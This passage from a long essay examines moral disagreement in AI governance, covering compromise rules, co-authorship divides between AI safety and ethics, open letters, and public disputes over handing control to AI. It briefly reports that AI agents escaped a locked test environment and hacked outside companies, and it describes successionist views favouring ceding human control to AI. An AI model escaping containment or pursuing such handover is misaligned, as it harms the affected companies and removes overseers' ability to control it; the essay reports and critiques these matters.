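The guessers had only a glimpse of the jar and one person's advice. Officials can have engineers check what Clara tells them about enforcement and consider her moral argument separately, so her disclosure is less likely to leave them worse off. They could avoid the pressure that Sah and colleagues describe by collecting advisers' answers in writing and discussing them after the advisers have left.

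### Compromises that maximise a sum or a product

People may still disagree after everyone has stated their aims honestly. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested two rules for finding a compromise. The sum rule adds up every group's benefits and chooses the proposal with the highest total. The product rule multiplies the benefits instead, as the Nash bargaining solution did for Ruth's and Martin's groups.

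One scenario concerns three groups of equal size and proposals to reduce the cost of a medical visit. Under one proposal, the first group saves $1 per visit and the other two save $101 each. Under another, each group saves $51.

| Savings | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum rule chooses the first proposal and the product rule the second. Multiplication makes proportional changes count equally, so raising a group's savings from $1 to $2 counts for as much as raising them from $50 to $100. This strongly favours whoever would otherwise get very little. (A third proposal in the scenario did worse than the equal one on both rules.)

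Moore and colleagues recruited US adults online, with 102 in each version of the experiment, and asked them to choose the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers. Others saw bar charts whose total area represented the sum, three-dimensional boxes whose volume represented the product, or both. The table shows their choices when the two rules gave different answers.

| What participants saw | Highest product | Highest sum | Remaining proposal |
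|---|---|---|---|
| Bar charts | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Boxes | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 29% |

People favoured the product rule even when their chart drew attention to the sum. They also preferred it to a sum rule with a penalty for inequality, and to the rule of choosing whatever is best for the worst-off group. The result from participants who saw only numbers is less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% of these participants chose it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so many of them may have found the figures confusing.

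The two rules usually lead to the same proposal. They led to different proposals in fewer than 1% of scenarios with savings of $1, $51 or $101, but in 17% when benefits could take any value from 1 to 101. The wording may also have influenced the result, since someone asked for the best compromise may look for an equal split, even if she would choose the highest total when asked for the best policy.

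The product rule's result also depends on the baseline from which gains are measured. If all three groups saved an extra $100 under either proposal, the unequal proposal would have the higher product, about 4.1 million compared with 3.4 million, even though the differences between the groups would be the same. Negotiators who used this rule for an AI bill would first have to agree on what each side would get without a deal.

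Ruth and Martin would also have to agree on who counts as a group, which neither rule determines. Otherwise they could both accept the product rule and still disagree about the law. Suppose one law gives three human groups benefits of 51 each and AI systems a benefit of 1, while another gives all four groups 31. If only the human groups count, the first law scores higher under the product rule, by 132,651 to 29,791. If AI systems count as a fourth group, the second law scores higher, by 923,521 to 132,651.

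Moore and colleagues' participants were outsiders with nothing at stake, and nobody in their scenarios thought another group's benefit was wrong. People behave differently in their own moral disputes. In experiments that adapted economic games to political issues, people with moral convictions bargained more aggressively and compromised less when they thought the other player disagreed with them, which is a problem for moral trade. A governance group could still use the preference for the product rule by asking members with no strong view on a clause to propose the compromise.

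### Deliberation

Discussion may change people's aims, which both rules treat as fixed. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people answers a survey, discusses balanced briefing material in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the survey again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held one in 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After the discussions, majorities in all four countries accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were dealing with AI.

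Such a condition works because it addresses a specific worry, that chatbots might deceive people. A condition that would reconcile Ruth and Martin is harder to think of, since no label on an AI system would settle whether its suffering matters. Moral convictions are also unusually resistant to the opinions of peers and majorities, so discussion may change fewer minds about moral status than about chatbot design. Changing one's mind may also be harder at work than in a deliberative poll, because an analyst may have to explain herself to the director who hired her, while poll participants are among strangers they may never meet again.

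## Observation of communities: publication networks, open letters and membership

In most of these experiments, researchers decided who worked with whom. People who study AI choose many of their own colleagues, and their co-authored papers are a public record of those choices. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses this record to measure how separate the AI safety and AI ethics communities are.

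### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics. Many irrelevant papers also matched, so they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard any paper that was not mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

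They then labelled a paper pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and just under 10% mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and studied the network of 4,564 authors who had written at least two.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same community. If the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen co-authors regardless of community, the share would have been about half, so the separation is large.

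But 51% of the authors in the network had mixed records, and the 83.1% figure seems to provide little information about them. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with their own side. These two figures give exactly 83.1% overall if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two. The calculation therefore appears either to omit the mixed authors or to assign each to a side.

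Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety authors to ethics authors. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% for 88.1%. They conclude that contact between the communities depends on a few individuals and would collapse without them. However, when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures fell only to 52.9% and 86.4%. Prolific researchers connect almost everyone in a network like this, so most of the concentration is unrelated to the divide between safety and ethics.

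The evidence on distance is mixed too. Chains of up to five steps linked 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were assigned at random. But they linked only 15.0% of pairs within the ethics community, so by this measure ethics authors were, on average, slightly closer to safety authors than to each other.

Co-authorship also reveals little about anyone's ethical views. Someone who tests chatbots for deception has no particular reason to write a paper with someone who audits hiring software, even if they share the same moral views. People who disagree deeply can also receive the same label. Roytburg and Miller's instructions to the language model listed the moral status of AI as a topic in AI ethics, so Ruth and Martin could write opposing papers on it and both count as ethics authors. The study also omits the reports and briefings in which think tanks and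 laboratories publish much of their governance work.

Roytburg and Miller think the causes of the divide are more social and institutional than intellectual. They point out that both communities want to understand how AI systems reach their decisions, although one calls this interpretability and the other transparency. They recommend joint conference tracks and shared tests, neither of which requires the communities to agree about ethics first. One such test would require a system to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups fairly.

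### Common ground in academic writing

People who never write together may still hold similar views. A discourse analysis of academic work on the ethics of artificial general intelligence compared 38 articles and books from an engineering database with 39 from a philosophy database, and included four more that appeared in both. The researcher collected them in May 2019, so they predate today's chatbots.

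Both groups of writers treated the risk to humanity's existence as the central ethical problem and believed that people alive today have extensive obligations to future generations. They also agreed on the need to understand consciousness better, partly because a conscious AI system might suffer.

Technical and philosophical writers disagreed more about who should be in charge. Technical writers wanted technical experts to have more authority, because they feared politicians would respond to short-term public anxieties. Philosophical writers doubted that anyone could be an expert on a technology that did not yet exist, and preferred wider participation. Technical writers were also more hopeful that an advanced AI system could discover moral facts. One philosophical writer objected that if there are no such facts, a system built to find them might treat arbitrary principles as facts.

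Technical writers were more sympathetic to moral rules than philosophical writers were, although the researcher had expected them to be keener on judging actions by their consequences. Both groups criticised utilitarianism. These findings are a reason not to guess colleagues' ethics from their profession, and they complicate the common view that technical work on AI risk is a utilitarian project.

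The comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on one researcher's reading, and some writers, such as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, are quoted on both sides. The search terms may also have produced some of the agreement on existential risk, because people who think artificial general intelligence is a fantasy are less likely to write articles about its ethics.

### More than two camps

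Bristow and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to divide the field into a safety camp and an ethics camp. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether it is dangerous to release powerful models openly, and whether AI companies have undemocratic amounts of power. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. For example, someone might fear losing control of AI but support open release because they fear a corporate monopoly even more.

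Many people belong to neither camp, including regulators, security professionals, open-source developers and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The divide does not follow party politics either, since some people on both the left and the right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and others on both sides dismiss it. Bristow and colleagues say in their abstract that the same lessons apply to the dispute between accelerationists and people who favour caution.

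Bristow and colleagues worry partly that belief in the two camps could make AI policy as polarised as the debates over climate change and Covid-19. Political scientists say "ideological sorting" occurs when opinions on separate issues line up into opposing blocs. This sorting makes stereotyping easier and leaves fewer people with mixed views who could explain each side to the other.

They would reduce the conflict by testing factual claims where possible, such as the claim that concern about extinction takes attention away from present harms. They also suggest that governments make different departments responsible for different kinds of harm. Officials could then work on both biased lending and loss of control over AI without agreeing which is worse, although the government would still have to decide how to divide the budget.

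Roytburg and Miller's data are compatible with this picture. Authors who work only on safety rarely collaborate with those who work only on ethics, but about half of the regular authors do some of both. A minister who knows only an adviser's supposed camp therefore knows little about the adviser's ethics, and would do better to ask.

### Three open letters

Open letters show who is willing to support a shared position publicly, though even a widely signed letter can be contested. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the pause as evidence of common ground between safety and ethics, but Bristow and colleagues describe how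 the letter angered researchers who thought it neglected the harm AI was already doing.

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

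The sentence gave no reason why extinction would be bad, so people who held the person-affecting view, people who held the impartial total view and some successionists could all sign it.

The statement did not propose any policy either, so the executives could sign it and keep building more powerful systems, which they did. Critics in AI ethics complain that talk of extinction benefits the executives' companies by making their products seem powerful and distracting from disputes over copyright and surveillance. The British government hosted an international summit on AI safety that November, but it is hard to know how much the statement contributed to it.

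Signers of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported on the unusual mix of signers. The institute itself was struck that Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, had signed the same letter as the Democratic official Susan Rice.

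This statement did give reasons, in a short introduction that lists concerns about people's livelihoods, freedom, dignity and control, as well as national security and extinction. All of these are about humans, so Martin could sign without hesitation. Ruth could sign too, but if her main reason was that superintelligent systems might suffer, readers wouldn't learn that from the text.

The demand for public support resembles Häggström's objection to Bostrom, that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of most of the world's people. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, director Anthony Aguirre complained that the companies had never asked humanity whether it approved. He said the institute had polled people, and that they found the companies' course unacceptable. Since the institute was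 campaigning for a ban, its poll is weaker evidence than an independent one.

The organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. As Granovetter's model suggests, each new name could reassure people who are waiting for others to sign first, but only if organisers publish the names quickly. When one such appeal was slow to add new signatures, a supporter complained that people who had kept quiet about AI risk could not use the list to find one another.

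The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day of its petition to ban superintelligence, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the total above 50,000. A subsequent count of 71,390 included 5,000 from another campaign group's petition. But Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's 2023 call for a pause. Silicon Valley did not heed the new petition either, and by the following summer the leading AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research.

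That belief appears in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of those companies published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow, or "pace", automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signers included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

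A copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signers on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed, but 267 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. So some people were uncomfortable signing publicly even though the request was cautious and had powerful supporters. Some of the anonymous signers may simply have wanted to avoid attention from journalists.

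The letter had 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August, still a small share of the companies' staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff had signed by the evening of the first day. The letter is good evidence that many prominent people wanted this option, but it does not show what most of their colleagues thought.

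The text says that AI could create a "dramatically better future", without saying for whom. Signers held different views. Dean Ball, who defends "human chauvinism", said only that failing to plan for a slowdown would be negligent. His colleague Vie McCoy hopes for a galaxy that humans share with a "pantheon" of artificial superintelligences. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, stressed that democratic processes should determine how fast AI advances. They signed the same text despite these differences, which Sunstein would call an incompletely theorized agreement.

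Nate Soares complained that the vague phrase "emerging risks" lets the public think of AI agents that hack companies, while signers may be thinking of AI that wipes out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase is ambiguous, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and justified because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer important signers. The organisers of a separate call for international limits on AI also left out the word "extinction" because they believed it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing.

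Mowshowitz's defence is convincing as long as the request is clear. People can build tools to verify a slowdown without agreeing on why they might need one. But the signers will have to decide what the tools should be able to do. McCoy promised to fight any permanent pause, while another signer, Micah Carroll, said the world might urgently want an indefinite ban. They could disagree as soon as a government asked how long a pause could last.

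The first responses to the letter included endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said after the hacking incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

### What shared premises can do for a community

Belonging to a community demands more than signing an open letter, which can take a minute and involve no contact with the other signers. Shared premises can also make it easier for members to work together. In effective altruism, people who already agree that they should compare causes by how much good they can do need not reargue that point whenever they choose a project, and they have a common vocabulary for discussing probabilities and scale. They may also trust one another with sensitive information or delegate decisions to one another, since in formal models advice is more reliable between people with similar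 goals.

Some of the best evidence that agreement on ethics helps a community comes from critics. According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI ethics complain that the safety side is better organised and coordinated than theirs, and more successful at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. These advantages do not prove that agreement on ethics was responsible, because generous donors might have achieved much the same with a less united group.

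*Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the AI safety community sustains itself. The community draws on effective altruism and related ideas, and its members meet through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Each activity supports the others. For example, a student might discover AI risk on a forum, get career advice from an organisation she found there, win an essay prize and then be hired by one of the judges. By then, she and her employer would understand each other easily. Someone who found the forum's moral assumptions bizarre would probably have dropped out long before being considered for the job.

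### What critics say it costs

That kind of recruitment can leave assumptions unexamined. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated research on existential risk. They said this approach depended on moral ideas that few people hold, including total utilitarianism, and that researchers who wanted to protect all of humanity should include a much wider range of people and values.

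Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, and trace those ideologies to eugenics. Defenders reply that this lumps together quite different ideas. The critics accept that nobody knows how many AI developers endorse the ideas. Bristow and colleagues sensibly suggest handling the dispute by separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. For example, someone could reject the hope of filling the galaxy with digital minds and still want AI systems that people can switch off.

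Cremer and Kemp's criticism is harder to dismiss, but it needs some qualification. Surveys show that effective altruists disagree about digital minds and about how much the distant future matters, so their views are more varied than the movement's best-known books suggest. The more serious problem may be that the most influential people hold a narrower range of views than the membership.

People can also suffer for dissenting. Cremer and Kemp reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish their paper and whether it would put their funding at risk. Matthew Barnett, who thinks it arbitrary to favour human values over those of AI systems, wrote that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for cofounding an AI company. In his view, slowing AI had become a sacred value in much of the movement, even though the case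 for it rests on uncertain factual assumptions.

Barnett's experience is weak evidence that effective altruists punish unusual ethical views. By his own account, the insult came from one person and was about his company. Someone who shared all his moral views but expected AI to kill everyone might have been just as angry. The responses to his post were also friendlier. One reader who disagreed with parts of it thanked him for keeping such views in the discussion, and another who had argued against him endorsed the thanks. Still, a junior researcher who saw the word "traitor" might decide to keep similar opinions to herself.

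The remaining criticism concerns legitimacy, because a small group with unusual values may end up shaping laws for everyone else. The group's defenders can answer that an argument is no worse for coming from an unrepresentative group, and that somebody has to notice a danger first. This is a good answer when the group warns about a risk that others can check, but it is much less convincing when the group decides what people should give up to reduce that risk. For example, whether to delay medical treatments for the sake of later generations is a moral choice, and the people who would wait for those treatments have as much right to make it as anyone.

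### AI ethics by the same standard

Many AI ethics researchers also believe that biased AI is a product of wider social inequality and that developers should answer for the harm they cause. These shared premises give them a common language and direct their attention to people whom engineers might overlook.

The AI ethics community has some of the same weaknesses as the AI safety community. According to Roytburg and Miller, its members choose collaborators from their own side almost as often as safety researchers do. People in AI safety complain that ethics researchers dismiss the possibility of uncontrollable AI without good arguments and mock language models as "spicy autocorrect". They also say people have suffered socially and professionally for raising concerns about catastrophe in good faith. An AI ethics researcher who began to take the risk of extinction seriously might therefore find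 it as awkward to tell her colleagues as Barnett found it to defend faster AI development.

AI ethics researchers have faced more opposition from outsiders. Some have been penalised at work for warning about harmful algorithms, often by companies that now claim to care about AI safety. Shared premises may have helped them persist, because an employer's disapproval is easier to withstand when colleagues elsewhere agree with you.

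AI ethics researchers have developed ways to involve people in designing the systems that affect them. This gives them a stronger claim to legitimacy than a group that reasons about humanity's interests from a distance. But professors who study disadvantaged communities do not automatically speak for them, any more than effective altruists speak for future generations.

A director who wanted a wider range of ethical views might consider hiring from both communities. This would probably bring in more disagreement about justice and about how much weight to give the future. It might do little for the dispute between Ruth and Martin, because none of the complaints that Bristow and colleagues collected from the two sides is about the welfare of AI systems. The two communities could resolve their differences without addressing that question.

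### People choose their communities

Suppose 80% of the staff at one institute hold the impartial total view, compared with 20% at another. The first institute may have persuaded its staff, hired people who already agreed, or lost those who disagreed. A survey taken on a single day would give the same result in all three cases, but the remedies would differ. More open debate might help in the first case, and wider recruitment in the second. In the third, the institute would need to find out why people were leaving.

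Comparing results has the same difficulty. If the first institute publishes twice as many reports, its shared premises may have saved time, or it may attract people who like to work fast. Public accounts are also selective. Barnett stayed and wrote about his treatment, but someone who left quietly, or who disagreed with everyone and was treated well, would have had less reason to write.

Researchers could learn more by asking people about their ethics before they join an organisation and every year afterwards, including those who leave. A fellowship programme could also use a lottery to assign equally qualified applicants to like-minded or mixed teams. This would make it easier to attribute differences in speed, factual errors and resignations to the teams themselves. The lottery would not show which team gave better advice on a question such as handover, because Ruth and Martin would mark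 the same report differently.

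## Case reports: what happened when views about humanity's future became public

Researchers can't randomly assign people to announce that AI should replace humanity, so evidence about what follows such an announcement comes mainly from cases in which someone stated a view about humanity's future, or a rival, colleague or reporter attributed one to them. A public statement may correct a mistake about what someone believes, improve the debate or make opponents more hostile.

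Cases are a poor guide to how often each outcome happens, because reporters are more likely to cover quarrels than friendly conversations. Suppose 1,000 people tell a colleague what they think about a future without humans, and 20 of the conversations end in a quarrel. If half of the quarrels become public but only 1% of the friendly conversations do, readers will hear of about ten of each and may conclude that half of such conversations go wrong, when only 2% do. Also, most of the people in the cases below were founders, executives or popular writers, who had less to fear from speaking than a junior analyst would.

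### Larry Page and Elon Musk

In the mid-2010s Elon Musk and the Google cofounder Larry Page, then friends, reportedly quarrelled over whether to favour humans over machines. Musk says Page called him a "speciesist". The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue at a party, gives a similar account in his book *Life 3.0*. He writes that Page saw digital life as a natural next step in evolution and expected things to go well if people let digital minds be free.

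Both accounts are other people's recollections, not Page's own, and Musk now runs an AI company that competes with Google. The word "speciesist" is also ambiguous. Page might have meant that a world without humans would be fine as long as machines flourished in it, or only that a digital mind's suffering would matter as much as a person's.

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and has cited the quarrel as one of his reasons. If he is right about his own motives, a private remark about ethics helped create one of Google's main rivals. The remark contributed much less to public debate, because the public heard only one side of the exchange, years later.

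In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo suggests that Musk has since come to accept the successionism he once wanted to fight. He has called humanity a "biological bootloader", after the small program that starts up a computer's main software, and said that humanity would have succeeded if superintelligence reached other stars. This could reflect a change of values or a resigned, half-joking forecast. He has also backed technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people keep an advantage. Someone who guessed his current ethics from the old quarrel could easily be wrong.

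### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team at Google that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 they worked with colleagues on a paper, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that large language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from their training data and can mislead people with fluent text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She set conditions for doing so and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her.

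Mitchell criticised Google's treatment of Gebru and lost her own job in February 2021. The company said she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of its systems.

Google disputes the reasons for both departures, so the case does not clearly show that it punished ethical criticism. The two researchers had criticised a technology that their employer wanted to sell, which is risky in most industries, but neither had announced an unusual view about who counts morally. Still, a junior colleague who saw what happened would probably have learned to be careful.

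The dispute made the paper far better known than it would have been otherwise. Thousands of people signed a letter of protest, and Google's chief executive apologised for the way Gebru's departure had led some employees to doubt their place at the company. But the people who started the public argument lost their jobs. A community that wants its members to speak freely would have to protect their jobs in advance, because a later apology does not reinstate them.

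### Stating a view on purpose

Daniel Faggella, who organises the "Worthy Successor" events, has tried to make it easier for people to state their views before others guess at them. People place themselves on his three-by-three matrix according to the future they want and the methods they would use to reach it. The futures range from keeping humanity much as it is to creating minds that go far beyond it, and the methods range from tight control to openness.

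Separating ends from means in this way prevents the common mistake of inferring people's policy views from the future they hope for. A successionist, who hopes for posthuman minds, may want governments to control every step towards them, and so may vote with people who hope such minds never exist. A minister who knew only that she was a successionist would probably expect her to oppose regulation.

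The matrix leaves out two other distinctions that matter in AI governance. It doesn't cover moral status, so Martin, who thinks only humans count, could share a square with someone who wants humans to stay in charge but would protect AI systems from suffering. It also records what people want but not what they expect, so someone who expects and dreads a machine takeover would mark the same square as someone who thinks the danger is imaginary.

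At Faggella's symposium in September 2025, the former US congressman Brad Carson argued that AI should remain a tool. Had he attended without speaking, a reader of the guest list might have mistaken him for a successionist. It is harder to tell whether he persuaded anyone, because Vox's reporter could name only the keynote speakers.

### Company positions on moral status

Companies publish positions too. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, its AI system, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The constitution treats Claude's moral status as a serious and deeply uncertain question. It also gives high priority to Claude not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development, and urges extreme caution about giving AI systems important powers that people could not later take back.

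Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wrote in his August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, that there is no evidence that today's systems are conscious, and that companies should avoid building systems that seem to be. He feared that people would otherwise start campaigning for AI rights and citizenship. In a later essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he called for very advanced AI that stays in the service of people.

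The two companies could share the same ethics even though their positions look opposed. Ruth, who would protect anything that can suffer, might agree with Anthropic if she thought there was a real chance that Claude had feelings, or with Suleyman if she thought there was almost none and worried that misplaced sympathy for machines would harm people. To find out whether the disagreement is moral, someone would have to ask both companies what they would do about a system that clearly suffered.

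Each position also suits the company that published it. Anthropic sells an AI system with a distinctive character and has a reputation for caution to maintain. Microsoft sells assistants to businesses, which would not want to consider an assistant's interests before switching it off. This does not make either company insincere, and whatever the motive, publishing a position lets outsiders later compare it with the company's conduct. But a company's position does not reveal what any particular employee believes, which became the main question in the dispute of autumn 2026.

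### Ball's silent consensus

On 22 October 2026 Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, gave a lecture at Harvard attacking what he called the silent consensus. The essay based on it, which OpenAI published as his own view, begins with a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than any competitor that relies on humans. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop managing it. Once this happens throughout the economy, markets may serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Humans might still live well, or a few people might hold all the power, but in each of these outcomes humanity as a whole no longer runs the world.

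According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said explicitly that people in the AI industry share an intuition that this outcome is inevitable. They could expect it without thinking it good. Ball was attributing a forecast to them and contrasting it with his own moral view that giving up human primacy would be wrong.

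Ball did not name or count the people who hold this view, but he was more specific about why he thinks they are mistaken. If someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would have predicted much more unemployment than there is. This is a reasonable warning against trusting their sense of timing, but weaker evidence that the change they expect won't happen eventually. Ball was also reconstructing predictions they may never have made. He admitted that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run by AI start beating those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.

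Ball works for a company that could benefit from his argument. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that he would help shape its policy on frontier AI and its internal governance. He has taken unusual care to separate his opinions from his employer's. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said he would keep an independent voice as a writer, and his interviewer noted that OpenAI had not asked to review the conversation. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), the first post on his team's blog, Ball states that posts there will convey only their authors' views. But OpenAI chose to host the blog, and a lecture in favour of human control does not hurt the company's standing with voters who fear losing that control.

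The Harvard Salient replied by attacking both Ball's interests and his ethics. It claimed that his job prevents him from saying that some human activities are better than others, because that would mean criticising how OpenAI's customers use its products. It also suggested that the restrictions he was considering would give a monopoly to a few companies, presumably including OpenAI. These are reasons to examine his proposals closely, but they don't show that his views are false.

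The Salient's objection to Ball's ethics is more useful. The Salient agrees with him that humans should remain in charge, but says he values human activity merely because it is human. It argues that people should stay in charge because they are capable of freedom and virtue, and that AI should help them become better. Critics could discover this disagreement about why human control matters only because Ball had stated his moral premise, so disclosure improved the argument in this case.

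### Two essays about handover

Teslo published her essay on 11 November, three weeks after moving to San Francisco. It opens with a man who builds AI at a large laboratory. He told her that once superintelligence exists, he can see no future for humanity except permanent rule by a machine that he hopes will be kind. He said he did not want this, but that it was much better than everyone dying.

His remark closely fits Ball's description. But it is one unnamed man's opinion, and Teslo had been in the city for less than a month. She reports often hearing people describe ceding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, and says successionism seemed much less common. She also warns that people who build a technology are not especially good at predicting its effects on society.

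Teslo told the New York Times that some of these builders in San Francisco wanted an outside force to stop them because they felt unable to stop on their own. Knowing this would be valuable to a legislator, who might otherwise assume that everyone at a company shares its objections to regulation. But the public learned of it from a visitor's account of private conversations, and a legislator cannot call unnamed people as witnesses.

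The blogger Scott Alexander publicly defended handover in his essay *Against Against Handover*, which describes several forms it could take. As Teslo reads him, he favours one he calls "God", in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned with their interests, and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

Because Alexander states a condition, his critics can say exactly where they disagree. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. That objection is mostly factual, and better tests might answer it. She also asks where most of humanity would give its consent, which no test of the AI could settle. Martin would reject the plan even if the AI were perfectly benevolent and a majority had voted for it. The man at the laboratory recommended nothing and gave no conditions, so a critic would have much less to dispute.

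In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a New York Times column translated into Bulgarian, Ezra Klein uses a thought experiment to isolate the moral question. Americans can press a red button that makes China far more powerful than any other country. In return they become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they can never take back the power they gave up. Klein thinks technologists are offering a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

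The example is useful because it leaves out the risk of extinction, so anyone who refuses to press the button must value something besides prosperity. But it is a flawed test of attitudes to AI, because an American might refuse out of national rivalry or dislike of the Chinese government, and a Chinese reader might press the button and still object to being ruled by a machine.

Klein also describes an exchange on *The Daily Show* with Jacob Coxon, who had raised concerns about OpenAI and Anthropic and came to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. When the host, Jon Stewart, mocked the utopia that AI's creators promise, Coxon interrupted to say that he believed in it. He expected a world without jobs in which everyone received a high income from automated production. Without the interruption, viewers might have assumed that because he feared the technology, he also disliked the future its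 makers were aiming for. Klein found, however, that what Coxon went on to say sounded much bleaker.

### What Axios reported about Anthropic

Within two weeks the dispute had turned to one company, Anthropic. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that nobody should be comfortable with handing society over to AI. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Neither mentioned Anthropic.

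On 25 November, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that executives outside Anthropic were resisting a view common inside it, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics told Axios this was a slippery slope towards giving up free will. According to a summary by the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, some employees associated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believed that humans both would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* described a milder belief, that humanity might eventually need to hand over certain decisions.

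Almost everyone accepts that AI systems should make some decisions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, pointed out that he lets Claude make decisions whenever it writes code for him. Far fewer people think that AI should govern. If a source told Axios that colleagues accepted the first claim, a reader could think they also accepted the second.

One of Axios's examples was a slide, revealed during a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* gives a fuller version and attributes it to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. In that version, the words about a god in a box appear in brackets within a question about what the company's vision should be in five, ten or fifteen years. Kaplan may have meant them seriously, or as a joke to start a discussion. The slide is several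 years old, and it is evidence of what one founder was willing to write for colleagues, not of what most staff now want.

The unnamed sources are also hard to assess. Employees may have needed anonymity to speak honestly about their own company. But some sources may have worked for competitors, and Yeni Şafak reports that competitors privately worried that talk of ceding control was increasing political opposition to AI. A competitor with that worry would have a reason to present the idea as Anthropic's alone.

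### Amodei's denial

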